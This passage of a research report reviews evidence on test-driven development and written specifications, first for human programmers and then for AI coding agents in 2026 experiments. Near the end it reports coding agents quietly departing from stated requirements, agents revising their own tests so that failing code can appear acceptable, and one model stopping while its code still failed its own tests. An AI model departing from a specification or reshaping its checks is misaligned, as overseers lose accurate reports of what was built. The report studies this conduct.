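Two earlier papers on IBM and Microsoft agree with these results. *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM* (Maximilien and Williams, 2003) reported about 50% fewer defects than in a similar system tested ad hoc, with minimal effect on productivity. *Evaluating the efficacy of test-driven development* (Bhat and Nagappan, 2006) reported that quality more than doubled in Windows and MSN projects, while writing the tests took at least 15% more time at the start. All four researchers also wrote the 2008 study, so these papers add less independent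 evidence than their number suggests.

### Projects on GitHub

Public repositories allow much larger comparisons. In *Analyzing the effects of test driven development in GitHub*, Borle, Feghhi and colleagues (2018) classified repositories archived in 2015 by how rigorously their developers practised TDD. They compared groups of these repositories with equal-sized control groups of projects that also contained at least one test file. They found very few significant differences and no visible benefit from TDD.

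The control projects also had tests, which may be why this result is closer to the experiments than to the IBM and Microsoft cases. But a repository is a poor record of how its developers worked, since a programmer who writes a test and then the code may commit both together. Public projects also differ in so many ways that a moderate effect could be hard to detect. Only 0.8% of the 256,572 projects with test files used strict TDD.

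### Whether the habit lasts

A course or an afternoon's experiment may be too short for people to get used to TDD. Fucci, Romano and colleagues therefore followed 30 third-year students at the University of Bari for several months. In November 2016, before learning about TDD, the students solved a programming task in whatever way they liked. In December, after training, they solved another with TDD. Five months later they solved one more task their own way and, the next day, one more with TDD.

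TDD had no significant effect on quality or productivity, but the students wrote significantly more tests with it. The number of tests was also the clearest sign that they had retained the method. Extra tests have little chance to improve quality in a small exercise, because much of their value comes months later, when someone changes the program and a test shows that the change has broken something.

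Latorre followed 30 professional developers who were new to TDD as they worked for a month on a realistic system. After a little practice they followed the prescribed steps 80% to 90% of the time, and all delivered a correct system. Only the most experienced developers worked as fast as they had before. The others lost time on design decisions and refactoring.

The longest record comes from an IBM team that used TDD for five years, over more than ten releases of a Java product. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice*, Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien reconstructed the team's history from existing data and found a lasting improvement in quality over the period before TDD. The team wrote its tests "before or while" it wrote the code, so its success did not depend on always writing tests first.

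Long-term use of test-first programming also creates work that short experiments do not measure. Sundelin and colleagues studied a financial system developed over eight years and found that its tests grew much faster than the rest of its code. Developers then have to clean up the tests and decide which to run first. This work counts as upkeep in the break-even condition, and the 15% to 35% estimate of initial development time does not include it.

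### Why the results disagree

Reviews that count favourable and unfavourable studies mostly show the same split between experiments and field studies. Santos, Spisak et al. compiled the counts from seven reviews. The table gives the external quality results for four of them, by Kollanus, Shull et al., Causevic et al. and Bissi et al.

| Review | Experiments: better / unclear / worse with TDD | Case studies and industrial projects: better / unclear / worse with TDD |
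|---|---|---|
| Kollanus | 2 / 4 / 1 | 9 / 1 / 0 |
| Shull and colleagues | 1 / 3 / 2 | 12 / 3 / 0 |
| Causevic and colleagues | 2 / 2 / 1 | 11 / 0 / 0 |
| Bissi and colleagues | 7 / 1 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 0 |

The reviews cover many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The review by Bissi and colleagues is the exception, as most of its experiments favoured TDD. The results depend partly on what counts as an experiment. Santos, Spisak and colleagues accepted only studies with random assignment and a controlled setting, and excluded those that combined TDD with another method. This left seven published comparisons with a usable result, of which two favoured TDD and five favoured the alternative.

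In *Why Research on Test-Driven Development is Inconclusive?*, Ghafari, Gross and colleagues (2020) identified five factors in study design that contribute to inconclusive findings on test-driven development (TDD): the definition of TDD, the participants, the tasks, the type of project and the comparison group. They also criticised the lack of attention to long-term effects.

Researchers often define TDD as writing tests first and pay little attention to the rest of the method, and participants do not always follow even that part. In the workshops that Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues ran, nearly three-quarters of the sessions were meant to use TDD, but on average only a third of the cycles began with a test. Some of the other cycles were legitimate refactoring, but the researchers still saw little strict TDD, which makes any benefit it might have harder to detect. Researchers who monitored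 developers outside the laboratory also found that those who say they use TDD seldom follow it strictly.

Most participants are new to TDD, and many had less than a week of experience with it. Professionals who have spent ten years writing tests after code also have a habit that works against the method. This habit may be reflected in the Bittium and F-Secure data, where programmers with more experience of testing tools seemed to do relatively worse with TDD, although the pattern was not statistically significant. Beginners may also dislike TDD. In an experiment by Romano and colleagues with 29 students, those who used TDD liked their way of working less than those who chose their own.

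Of the 12 studies that Ghafari and colleagues classified by task, ten used small invented exercises, and nearly all started with new code. Professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing systems, where old tests can reveal regressions but code without tests may be hard to test. Developers at Nokia Siemens Networks who had used TDD for three years found it unsuitable for fixing bugs that were hard to reproduce. Rafique and Misic found larger gains in quality on larger tasks, so small exercises may understate how much TDD improves quality.

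These weaknesses bias the results in opposite directions. Beginners, small tasks and short sessions tend to make TDD look worse than it would be for a practised team, while waterfall comparisons and teams that chose TDD for themselves tend to make it look better. Santos, Vegas and colleagues point out that studies lasting for years usually report the best results. Those are also mostly case studies of professional teams with a waterfall comparison, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from long practice.

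A better study would randomly assign experienced TDD users and experienced iterative test-last programmers to real maintenance work and count their hours and defects for a year or more. No study in this literature comes close to this design, which would be very expensive to carry out.

### Having tests and writing them first

The findings conflict, but they fit together fairly well if most of the benefit comes from having tests. Teams that used TDD had far fewer defects than teams that tested little or informally. When the comparison group tested its code in similarly small steps, the advantage almost disappeared. The IBM team that wrote tests "before or while" it coded also kept its improvement for years.

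The same explanation fits the loss of productivity. Writing tests takes time in either order, and the meta-analysis found the largest loss where TDD users did much more testing than the comparison group. So the 15% to 35% estimate is probably close to the effect of going from little testing to thorough testing. A team that already tests each piece of code as it goes would presumably lose less productivity by writing the tests first, and would also gain less.

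Order may still matter indirectly, because it affects whether people write tests. Once the code seems to work, a programmer with a deadline has a reason to skip them, as most of George and Williams's comparison group did. A programmer who must write a failing test before starting the code can't put off testing. This would explain why the students in Turin and Bari wrote more tests under TDD without producing measurably better programs.

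However, writing more tests does not always produce better ones. *A Comparative Case Study on the Impact of Test-Driven Development* compared one TDD project with two iterative test-last projects and found that the TDD project's tests covered significantly more of its code. In an experiment by Tosun and colleagues with 24 professionals, tests written under TDD caught more deliberately planted faults and covered more of the code's branches (the alternative paths a program can take), but reached fewer of its methods (named blocks of code that each do one job).

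### What carries over to coding agents

The estimates of extra time apply least well to AI agents, because they come from people who had to think up and type every test, whereas an agent can draft a full set in minutes. With an agent, the extra time is mostly the time a person needs to review the tests. The human studies contain no figure for this, since nobody had to approve the programmers' tests before the coding began.

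The benefit to discipline is also less relevant to agents. A person can learn over months to stop skipping tests, as the Bari students seem to have done, but an agent doesn't build habits from one task to the next. It works from its training and the instructions and files available to it. A team can instead set up its repository to reject any change that arrives without tests. The most reliable effect of TDD on people is that they write more tests, and this rule secures the same effect with an agent, whether it writes them before or after the code.

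Small steps might help agents, but for other reasons. Erdogmus and colleagues suggest that a programmer who works on one test at a time has less to keep in mind and can repair a failure while the problem is still fresh. Some of this depends on human memory and attention, but an agent would also have fewer places to look for the mistake when a test fails after a ten-line change than after a thousand-line change. Only experiments on agents can settle whether this saving is worth the tokens for many more test runs.

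Studies of AI agents need fair comparisons as much as studies of human programmers do. If researchers compare an agent that receives a spec and tests with an agent that receives neither, they will repeat the mistake of the waterfall comparisons and will not know whether the spec or the tests helped. They need a third group in which the agent writes tests after the code, and preferably a fourth in which it gets the spec without the tests.

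The largest gap is that the main experiments on test order did not vary the specification. The researchers gave both groups the same written requirements, so both already had what this report calls an external specification. If the task had been the password-reset link, every participant would have read that the link expires 30 minutes after the system sends it, and the groups would have differed only in when they wrote the test for it. Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues acknowledge that their participants knew all the requirements from the start, and that writing tests first might help more when requirements are unclear or likely to change, because it can expose a missing requirement early.

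The weak results for test order are therefore poor evidence against specification-first oversight. An experiment by Karac and colleagues is more relevant because it varied the task description instead of the order of work. They gave graduate students new to TDD either a coarse description or one divided into smaller parts, and those given the more detailed one produced significantly better programs.

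## Experiments that vary the specification given to an agent

An agent can attempt the same task hundreds of times without remembering earlier attempts, so researchers can vary its instructions far more finely than Karac and colleagues could with their students. Several experiments from 2026 do this. Their results differ on how much a specification helps, mostly because some specifications contained information the agent would not have found on its own and others did not.

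### Cutting a Spec Kit document down to a user story

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Jakub Smékal of Stanford used five bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of 500 GitHub issues that uses hidden tests to check whether a change resolves the issue. For each bug, Smékal wrote a full spec with eight sections based on the Spec Kit template, then removed sections one at a time or nearly all at once. Another version contained only the output of the failing test. A twelfth prompt contained the finished fix, and Smékal used it as a check and excluded it from the analysis. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ran on each prompt 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 2,700 runs.

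The table shows how cost and the number of turns changed when parts of the full spec were missing. A turn is one step in which the model responds and runs a command. The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals.

| Missing from the spec | Change in cost | Change in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the user story | +29.7% (+5.1 to +58.7) | +16.4% (+4.9 to +30.7) |
| Everything except requirements and success criteria | +26.4% (−2.8 to +62.6) | +16.0% (−0.6 to +35.3) |
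| Acceptance scenarios | +11.6% (−5.3 to +32.3) | +7.0% (+1.6 to +14.1) |
| User story and its scenarios | +10.3% (−8.8 to +34.2) | +7.3% (−1.8 to +19.0) |
| Any one of the other five sections | −5.4% to −2.4%, none clearly different from zero | −1.6% to −0.4%, none clearly different from zero |

When sections were removed one at a time, only removing the acceptance scenarios consistently added turns. Removing the success criteria, which state the same requirement in general terms, made no measurable difference. Smékal concludes that concrete cases help and abstract statements of the goal do not. But the sections overlap, so an agent that loses one can often find the same fact in another, and removing them one at a time will understate how much each one helps.

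The increase for the bare user story ranged from 13% on one task to 115% on another. The more common 95% interval for the average effect runs from a fall of 0.3% to a rise of 66.8%. Without the acceptance scenarios, the agent needed 20.1% more turns at low reasoning effort but only 2.1% more at maximum effort, presumably because a model that reasons at length works out the missing cases anyway.

No cut measurably changed the solve rate, which had little room to rise because the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time and the fifth 86% of the time. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about cost but very little about reliability. One result suggests that the solve rate might fall if the agent had even less information. At low effort, it fixed one of the Astropy bugs in 47% of runs when it received only the test output, compared with 99.6% when it received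 the structured specs.

The savings in money are also small. An average run cost 12 cents at low effort and 56 cents at maximum effort, so a 30% saving is roughly 3 to 17 cents. A developer paid $60 an hour earns 17 cents in ten seconds. Even with a model ten times as expensive, the saving would pay for less than two minutes of the developer's writing time. Smékal did not count authoring time. A language model drafted the specs from the original issues, and someone then edited them by hand.

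### Requests as people write them

Most requests to coding agents contain far less detail than a Spec Kit document. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 requests developers had typed and found that 88% stated only the problem or the wanted feature, with at most minor details such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the issues in two SWE-bench collections were that sparse. The researchers then sorted the text of 381 of the SWE-bench issues by the kind of information it contained, and had seven models attempt each task from the full issue and from a sparse, casually worded version.

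The sparse requests lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 6.4 percentage points, from starting levels between 34% and 54%. They also cost slightly more with six of the seven models, because the agents took extra steps looking for the missing information.

On bug fixes, most of the loss came from leaving out what the software should do instead, which lowered each of four models' scores by between 7.1 and 8.9 points. Leaving out reproduction steps, details of the computing environment and other extras lowered scores by 1.8 points altogether, which could be chance. In the password-reset example, "old reset links still work" describes the problem, and "a link should stop working 30 minutes after the system sends it" describes the correct behavior. A request for a new feature already includes what the user wants, and the most useful addition was the reason for wanting it. This made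 a difference of 3.4 points on average, though only one model showed a clear effect.

Casual wording alone made no consistent difference. The seven models were weaker than the best available ones, which may infer more of what a request leaves out.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing human-written specs, although people wrote the issues for other maintainers, not for agents. Smékal cites another analysis of human-written issues, with partly conflicting results. Khatib and colleagues looked at 433 issues and found that agents were more likely to succeed when the issue included a suggested fix, a reproduction script or a pointer to the faulty code. That is a correlation, and issues with a good reproduction script may describe easier bugs. Kim and colleagues removed the reproduction steps from the same issues, which is a better test.

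Larger projects need more than one extra sentence. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) tested agents on rebuilding small open-source projects from requirements that ranged from a short request of about 270 tokens to a full document of about 6,200. The full document gave the best results for four of the six models. Those four did worse when they instead received the short request followed by answers to every question they could have asked about it. They apparently work better from an organised document than from the same requirements scattered through a transcript, which is a reason to write a spec after a long chat instead of relying on the chat.

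*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on 100 jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client, whose knowledge came from the real client's conversations, and then had to build the software without further help. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed every acceptance test on 67 jobs. Models that answered questions about the requirements more accurately also delivered more working software (correlation 0.89), but a more capable model would do better at both even if questioning the client didn't help.

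In the real conversations, 69% of the requirements that clients left out of their first request and revealed later came up in the first quarter of the conversation. A team that froze its spec at that point would have missed the other 31%.

### Specifications that agents write for other agents

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate specification phase on ProgramBench, a set of 200 command-line programs that includes FFmpeg and SQLite. For each program, an agent receives the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests, typically several hundred per program, measure how closely the new program's behavior matches the original's.

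In the ordinary setup, one agent explores the program and writes the code in the same session. In SpecFirst, a first agent only explores. It tries extreme inputs, provokes errors, combines options and compares outputs, then records its findings in a document with six headings. A second agent, running the same model in a new session, reads the document and writes the code. It can still run the original program if something is unclear.

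The gains were statistically significant for all four models. The relative gains ranged from 6.9% to 21.3%, while the cost rose by 48% to 130%. The last column shows the extra cost per percentage point gained.

| Model | Tests passed, without and with a spec | Cost per program, without and with a spec | Extra cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% → 40.8% | $2.56 → $3.79 | $0.17 |
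| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% → 31.4% | $2.03 → $3.17 | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% → 41.8% | $0.35 → $0.53 | $0.07 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 59.0% → 65.1% | $2.54 → $5.85 | $0.54 |

One of the programs, a template tool called gomplate, illustrates how a written record can help. Without the separate phase, GPT-5.5 listed all of gomplate's function groups in its fourth turn, then never referred to six of them again. The finished program lacked those six and failed 126 tests as a result.

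SpecFirst uses more computation than direct runs, which may explain some of its gain. Chen and colleagues argue that a higher turn limit would not have helped the direct runs, because none reached the limit of 1,000 turns. The agents stopped by choice after a median of 22 to 177 turns, depending on the model. But one SpecFirst run with GPT-5.5 costs as much as 2.3 direct runs, so a team could instead pay for a second direct run to compare the new program with the original and repair the differences. Without a control group that spends the same money this way, the experiment can't separate the effect of the document from the effect of a second look at the program.

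The SpecFirst specs also differ from what a product team writes, because the right answer already existed in a working program and the agent only had to discover it. This resembles replacing an old login system whose behaviour must stay the same. An agent cannot discover how long a new kind of reset link should last by probing an existing program. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person who answers questions could take the program's place, but they did not test this. No one approved their specs, which count as external only because a separate session wrote them.

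*WiseSpec* (Tian, 2026) applied a similar idea to changes in existing repositories. Its agent collects relevant code, writes structured requirements, generates code and tests from them, and revises the requirements if the tests fail. On 100 tasks from each of three SWE-bench collections, it solved 2 to 11 more than Claude Code with the same model. On the hardest collection, with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, the count rose from 53 to 56.

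These results are hard to credit to the requirements alone, because WiseSpec also adds rounds of testing and revision. Tian reports no costs. Many of Claude Code's changes failed before any test ran because the tools could not apply them to the code. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, only 72% of Claude Code's changes applied, compared with 100% of WiseSpec's. Of the changes that applied, half of Claude Code's were correct, compared with 39% of WiseSpec's. Some of WiseSpec's advantage may therefore come from producing valid changes more often.

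In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) kept the Spec Kit steps and added checks of each document against the repository. In 128 runs, the average quality score from an AI judge rose by 0.15 on a scale of 1 to 5.

### Writing a spec compared with receiving a correct one

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of whether a coding agent should be given a spec or write its own. Claude Opus 4.8 was run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, writing its own spec before coding in one condition and receiving a correct one in another. Agents with access to the accepted fix and the tests had prepared the correct specs, and further checks were meant to keep the specs from revealing the fix.

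The agent solved 85.0% of the issues with no spec, 83.8% to 85.6% when it wrote a machine-checked formal spec itself, and 94.0% to 96.2% when it received a correct one. About 3 points of the gain from a correct spec came from learning which functions to change, since an agent that received only this information solved 88.2%.

Only 56% of the agent's own specs passed a review by other agents. Most of the failures described some of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest, which fits the result. The agent had the same issue and repository whether or not it wrote a spec, so writing one added no new information. In SpecFirst, by contrast, the first agent could pass on hundreds of observations of a running program.

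Ma and colleagues also tried specifications in EARS, the sentence pattern that Kiro uses. Because nobody can prove code correct against prose, they had other agents search for inputs on which the code change behaved differently from the accepted fix.

| What the agent worked from | Passed the hidden tests | Also survived the search for differences |
|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% | 58.2% |
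| The issue and its own EARS spec | 84.2% | 57.2% |
| The issue and a correct EARS spec | 97.8% | 80.0% |

Under closer inspection, the correct prose spec raised the agent's score by almost 22 points, so Ma and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that a prose spec gives none of the improvement of a formal one. They base that conclusion on the 17.8 points of the prose spec's successes that disappeared under the same inspection. Ordinary tests showed only 13 points of the gain, so a study that relies on them may undervalue a good spec.

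The figures are probably an upper limit, because a developer who writes a spec before the code exists has not seen the fix and will leave gaps and make mistakes that these specs did not contain.

### Correct specs that agents do not follow

Even a correct spec leaves many failures. Chen and colleagues examined 50 failed tests from SpecFirst and traced each to its cause:

- In 52%, the spec was right and complete, but the code did something else.
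- In 26%, the spec mentioned the behaviour too vaguely, for example by requiring an error without saying which code the program should return.
- In 10%, the spec left the behaviour out.
- In 4%, the spec was wrong.
- The remaining 8% came from the test environment.

With a sample of 50, the true value of the first figure could easily be 40% or 65%. Either way, better specs alone would leave a large share of the failures in place. A typical case was an option that the program recognised and then ignored.

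Some departures from the specification are closer to choices than oversights. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) examines cases in which an agent concludes that it is allowed to handle a requirement differently from what the task states. One method puts the agent in the role of an adviser, has it report such choices, and then asks it to reconsider them. With GPT-5.6 Luna, this raised the pass rate from 43.4% to 49.6%. Repeating the task description and asking the agent to look for mistakes raised it only to 44.2%, and asking directly about departures, without the adviser's role, produced no improvement. A reviewer may therefore learn little from simply asking an agent whether it kept to the spec.

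### When leaving something out helps

More detail can also mislead a model. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) compares the code that ten models wrote from original and altered descriptions of programming problems. One set of changes removed a single constraint, and another replaced precise words with vaguer ones.

On HumanEval, whose problems consist of a function's name and a short description, removing one constraint lowered the success rate by 11.8 points on average. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, it lowered the rate by only 0.9 points. Contest problems include a full explanation, numerical limits and worked examples, so a fact removed from one place often still appears in another. The overlap between sections in Smékal's specs would have had the same effect.

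The average change on LiveCodeBench is small because losses and gains partly offset each other. For a typical model, removing a constraint broke about 39 correct solutions and repaired 29 wrong ones. In one repaired case, the task was to find the shortest trip that visits every city on a road network. The description gave an upper limit for the length of a road and warned about overflow, meaning numbers too large for the computer to store. With the limit, the model used a formula based on the longest single road, which is wrong for most networks, but without it the model correctly used the longest route between two cities.

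Akli and colleagues attribute such cases to misplaced memory, in which a familiar word or number leads the model to recall a solution from training that does not fit the problem. As evidence, they cite 27 problems that at least two models solved only after a constraint was removed, and 69 that at least two solved only after the wording was made vaguer. But chance would produce similar counts. If the problems that each model solved only after these changes had been distributed randomly among the 1,055 problems, about 31 and 58 would have met the same condition.

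The explanation may still be right for individual problems. But the models wrote each program in a single attempt and never ran it. On the road problem, the faulty program printed 14 for a worked example whose answer was 11, and a coding agent would have found the error by running the example. The study supports keeping irrelevant limits and jargon out of a spec, but not leaving out decisions, since removing constraints did more harm than good on average in both collections.

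### Which tasks gain most

Specs can help most where an agent often fails for lack of information, as with bug reports that describe only the symptom. In *RealSWE*, sparse requests lowered scores by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features. Specs also help with programs that have many small, independent behaviours, because an agent can overlook some of them, as it did with gomplate. The gains are smallest for well-described fixes to popular open-source projects, at least with a model that already solves nearly all of them.

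Whether harder tasks gain more depends on the model. Chen and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5.5 improved most on the hardest programs, by 9.2 points against 5.2 on the easiest, but the other three models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gained 7.7 points on easy programs and 0.9 on hard ones. A weaker model may be unable to build what the spec describes.

The layout of the spec seems to matter less than its content. Chen and colleagues compared three formats on 50 programs with GPT-5.4-mini. Free-form notes raised the share of tests passed from 55.9% to 60.7%, OpenSpec's format raised it to 61.7%, and their own six-heading format raised it to 62.6%. With so few programs, the differences between formats could be due to chance.

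### What an extra percentage point costs

Each point in the SpecFirst table cost between 7 and 54 cents, but a point is only another 1% of the tests for one program, and a program that passes 65% of its tests is not usable. With GPT-5.5, the share of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests rose from 5.5% to 16.5%, at an extra $3.31 per program. That works out to about $30 for each additional program at that level, and about $66 for each additional program that passed at least 95%.

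Changing the model raised the pass rate more than adding a spec did, and it cost less. Without a spec, GPT-5.5's pass rate was 25 points higher than Qwen3.5-397B's, and it cost two cents less per program. Adding a spec raised the Qwen model's pass rate by 7 points and cost $1.23. Farrag's claim that specification discipline matters more than model capability does not hold on this benchmark.

The price of an improvement also depends on whether a team counts passed tests or finished tasks. *CodeSpec* (2026), a method that uses executable specs to add features to existing projects, passed 49.9% of the tests across 200 tasks at 16 cents per task. A simpler agent with the same model passed 43.4% at 9 cents, so each extra percentage point cost about one cent per task. But CodeSpec finished only three more tasks, 28 against 25. On a set of 100 tasks, it passed more tests than the simpler agent but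 finished fewer tasks, 17 against 24.

Specifications can also bring diminishing returns. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), agents that wrote down how the code should behave before writing tests to find bugs in it used 38% more tokens in total, and 16% more per bug found, than agents without specs. These figures imply that they found roughly 57 bugs instead of 48, and that each additional bug took about 10 million tokens, twice the average per bug without specs.

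None of these prices includes a person's time. No experiment here recorded how long developers took to write specs for an agent. Handwritten specs may be rare. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found 277 specs in 18 student projects, and the students had declared only three handwritten. Agents had demonstrably added 69% of the specs, and the origin of most others was unclear. The realistic measure of a person's time is therefore how long it takes to check and correct a draft, which can be long for a large change. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, the agent went through its spec 14 times before a round turned up no more faults. At 35 minutes a round, this took about eight hours and produced around 85 corrections before any coding began.

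The break-even condition gives a rough estimate of how much human time the measured gains could justify. If a developer takes two minutes to add the desired behaviour to a bug report, and this prevents failure in 8% of cases, it saves time overall when a failed attempt wastes more than 25 minutes. If someone spends an hour on a prose spec as good as those in SWE-Proof, the 22-point gain saves time overall when a faulty change wastes more than about 4.6 hours. If the spec achieves only half that gain, because its author has not seen the fix, the threshold rises to about 9 hours.

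## Experiments in which agents write or receive tests first

A test written before the code is an external specification only if someone other than the implementing agent wrote or approved it. A test that the agent writes for itself will include any mistake the agent made in interpreting the request.

*TDD inside the agent loop* (Böckeler, 2026) describes three ways to use TDD with an agent. A person can define the test scenarios and leave the agent to write code that passes them. The agent can write a failing test and wait for a person to check it. Or the agent can do everything itself, which Böckeler considers by far the most common arrangement, but then there is no external specification.

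Telling an agent to write its own tests first has mostly raised costs without clearly improving quality. Systems that repeatedly run tests and make the agent fix the failures have produced larger gains.

### Telling an agent to follow TDD

Many developers put a line about test-driven development (TDD) in their agent's instructions. In *Red/green TDD*, Willison (2026) calls "Use red/green TDD" a "pleasingly succinct way to get better results" from a coding agent. Red stands for a failing test and green for a passing one.

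Böckeler tried test-driven development (TDD) with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three small programs: a validator for medical appointment codes, a report generator and a loyalty-points system. Some runs had TDD instructions and some did not, but every run had to produce tests that executed at least 80% of the code. Because both groups tested their work, the comparison is fairer than in many studies of human programmers. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then ranked the programs without being told how the agent had written them.

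| Program | Tests per run without TDD | Tests per run with TDD | Tokens with TDD, relative to runs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment codes | 58–61 | 20–21 | 8.5 times |
| Report generator | 75–107 | 25–51 | 3.0 times |
| Loyalty points | 69–74 | 21–22 | 4.9 times |

A run without TDD came first in four of five comparisons. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because three of the comparisons used the same two report generators as their non-TDD entries. Opus also ranked those two in opposite orders in the first and second comparisons, so a difference of one or two places means little. The token ratios overstate the difference in cost because they count text reread from the cache, which is cheaper, the same as new text.

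The small steps seem to have caused most of the extra token use. In two more runs on the report generator, the agent wrote the tests first but did not work through them one at a time. These runs used fewer tokens than the ordinary runs and ranked second and fifth out of six.

The smaller TDD test suites caught 77% to 94% of deliberately planted faults, about the same as the larger suites' 84% to 92%. But faults can only be planted in code that exists, so this measure misses behaviour the agent never built. According to Opus's reading of the transcripts, TDD did worse on such omissions. The ordinary runs planned the data structures and edge cases before writing anything, while the TDD runs tended to keep whatever design the first test suggested and leave out behaviour the agent had not thought to test. In one comparison, both TDD report generators crashed on malformed input.

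A much larger experiment from September 2026 also found no benefit. GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a program in Rust for Zstandard, a data-compression format with a detailed public specification. The agent attempted the task 80 times with each of 26 prompts at each of two levels of reasoning effort. Most of the prompts named a testing technique or tool. A run succeeded only if the program passed every hidden test. The TDD prompt and 17 others did worse than a prompt with no instructions about testing.

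Most of the differences were small. The prompt "make no mistakes", included as a joke, scored slightly higher than no instruction, which suggests that the ranking is partly due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the TDD prompt did not help than that it did harm.

With the TDD prompt, the agent wrote about twice as many tests, and in 67 of 160 runs it had a failing test before it had written much code, compared with none of the 160 runs without instructions. But many of the tests were too easy. Zstandard can split compressed data into four streams, and the agent often tested this with four identical streams, so those tests could not detect whether the program mixed the streams up. Writing tests early may make easy tests more likely, because it is not yet clear which parts of the code will be difficult.

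Nine of the prompts named formal methods, meaning tools that prove properties of a program or search a model of it for errors. Seven of the nine did worse than no instruction. The agent usually proved statements that had little to do with the likely bugs, and some of its proofs assumed their own conclusion. In one run, a tool found an overflow that could occur in the agent's simplified model but not in the real program, and the agent added unnecessary code to prevent it. Kani, a tool that can check the Rust code itself, led the agent to fix a significant bug in one run out of 160. Similarly, in the SWE-Proof experiment, formal specs helped only when the agent received correct ones.

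### Whether an agent's own tests matter

Whether agents write tests before or after the code would matter little if they gained nothing from their own tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. How often a model wrote tests had little to do with how many issues it solved. GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

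Models can succeed for different reasons, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four models. They told two to write at least one new test file and the other two to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved, before and after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
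| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved issues was statistically significant. The tests may still have helped, because the 95% interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. If the observed losses are real, Kimi and DeepSeek used about 12 million input tokens on testing for each additional issue they solved, compared with an average of about one million per solved issue. The testing might still be worthwhile for a team, since the tokens may cost less than the time a developer would need to finish the job.

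These runs do not measure test-first work. In runs that created test files, the first one appeared on average about 40% of the way through, and all the agents could also run the project's existing tests. Many of the files were also not tests in the usual sense. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four statements that print a value for every one that checks a value. A print statement helps an agent see what a program does, but it doesn't define what would count as a failure.

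The permanent tests that agents add to a project look more conventional. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' tests with people's in public TypeScript projects. The typical agent-written test contained two checks, compared with one for people. In the three projects where the researchers could measure it, agents' tests increased the share of code that the test suite executes about as much as people's did. However, a test can execute a line of code and still expect the wrong result.

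### Making the agent run and revise its tests

*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for tests that an agent writes itself. The system enforces the test-first order instead of relying on a prompt. In the first phase, the agent reads the repository and has to submit tests for a missing function. In the second, it writes the function, and the system runs the tests and returns the results. The agent may then change the function, the tests or both, for up to ten rounds.

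Yu and colleagues compared TDD-Agent with mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that works through a command line, on 455 functions from eight Python projects. They used the projects' own tests, which TDD-Agent could not see, to judge whether each function was correct.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | TDD-Agent, up to 5 rounds | TDD-Agent, up to 10 rounds | Change in input tokens with 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
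| GPT-5-mini | 61.3% | 77.4% | 78.2% | +34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.2% | 88.1% | 90.8% | +3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 53.0% | 58.5% | 59.3% | +22% |

Extra token use cannot explain most of the gain, because TDD-Agent achieved most of it with five rounds, while using between 7% fewer and 10% more input tokens than mini-SWE-agent. But TDD-Agent also has special tools for navigating a repository, so the comparison does not show how much the tests contributed.

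Thinking about tests first had only a small effect by itself. Yu and colleagues asked models to formulate tests before answering programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, without running and revising their code. This beat the best of the other prompting methods by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points.

The tests improved along with the code. Yu and colleagues ran each round's tests against the correct version of the function and found that later tests contained fewer false assumptions and caught more planted faults. An agent that had to keep its first tests would sometimes have changed correct code to satisfy a wrong test. But the freedom to revise tests weakens oversight, because the agent decides which is wrong when code and test disagree, and no one outside has specified what the function must do. Qwen sometimes stopped even though its code still failed its own tests.

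### Pointing the agent to tests that already exist

A project's existing tests are external to the agent because the maintainers wrote them, and they describe behaviour that the agent's change must preserve. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a tool that identifies which of these tests a change could break. (Rehan's unrelated project of the same name turns descriptions of behaviour into prompts for agents.) The tool works out which code each test depends on and writes a text file listing the relevant tests for each source file. After making a change, the agent looks up the files it edited, runs the tests listed for them and fixes any failures.

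The main experiment used 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that ran on consumer hardware.

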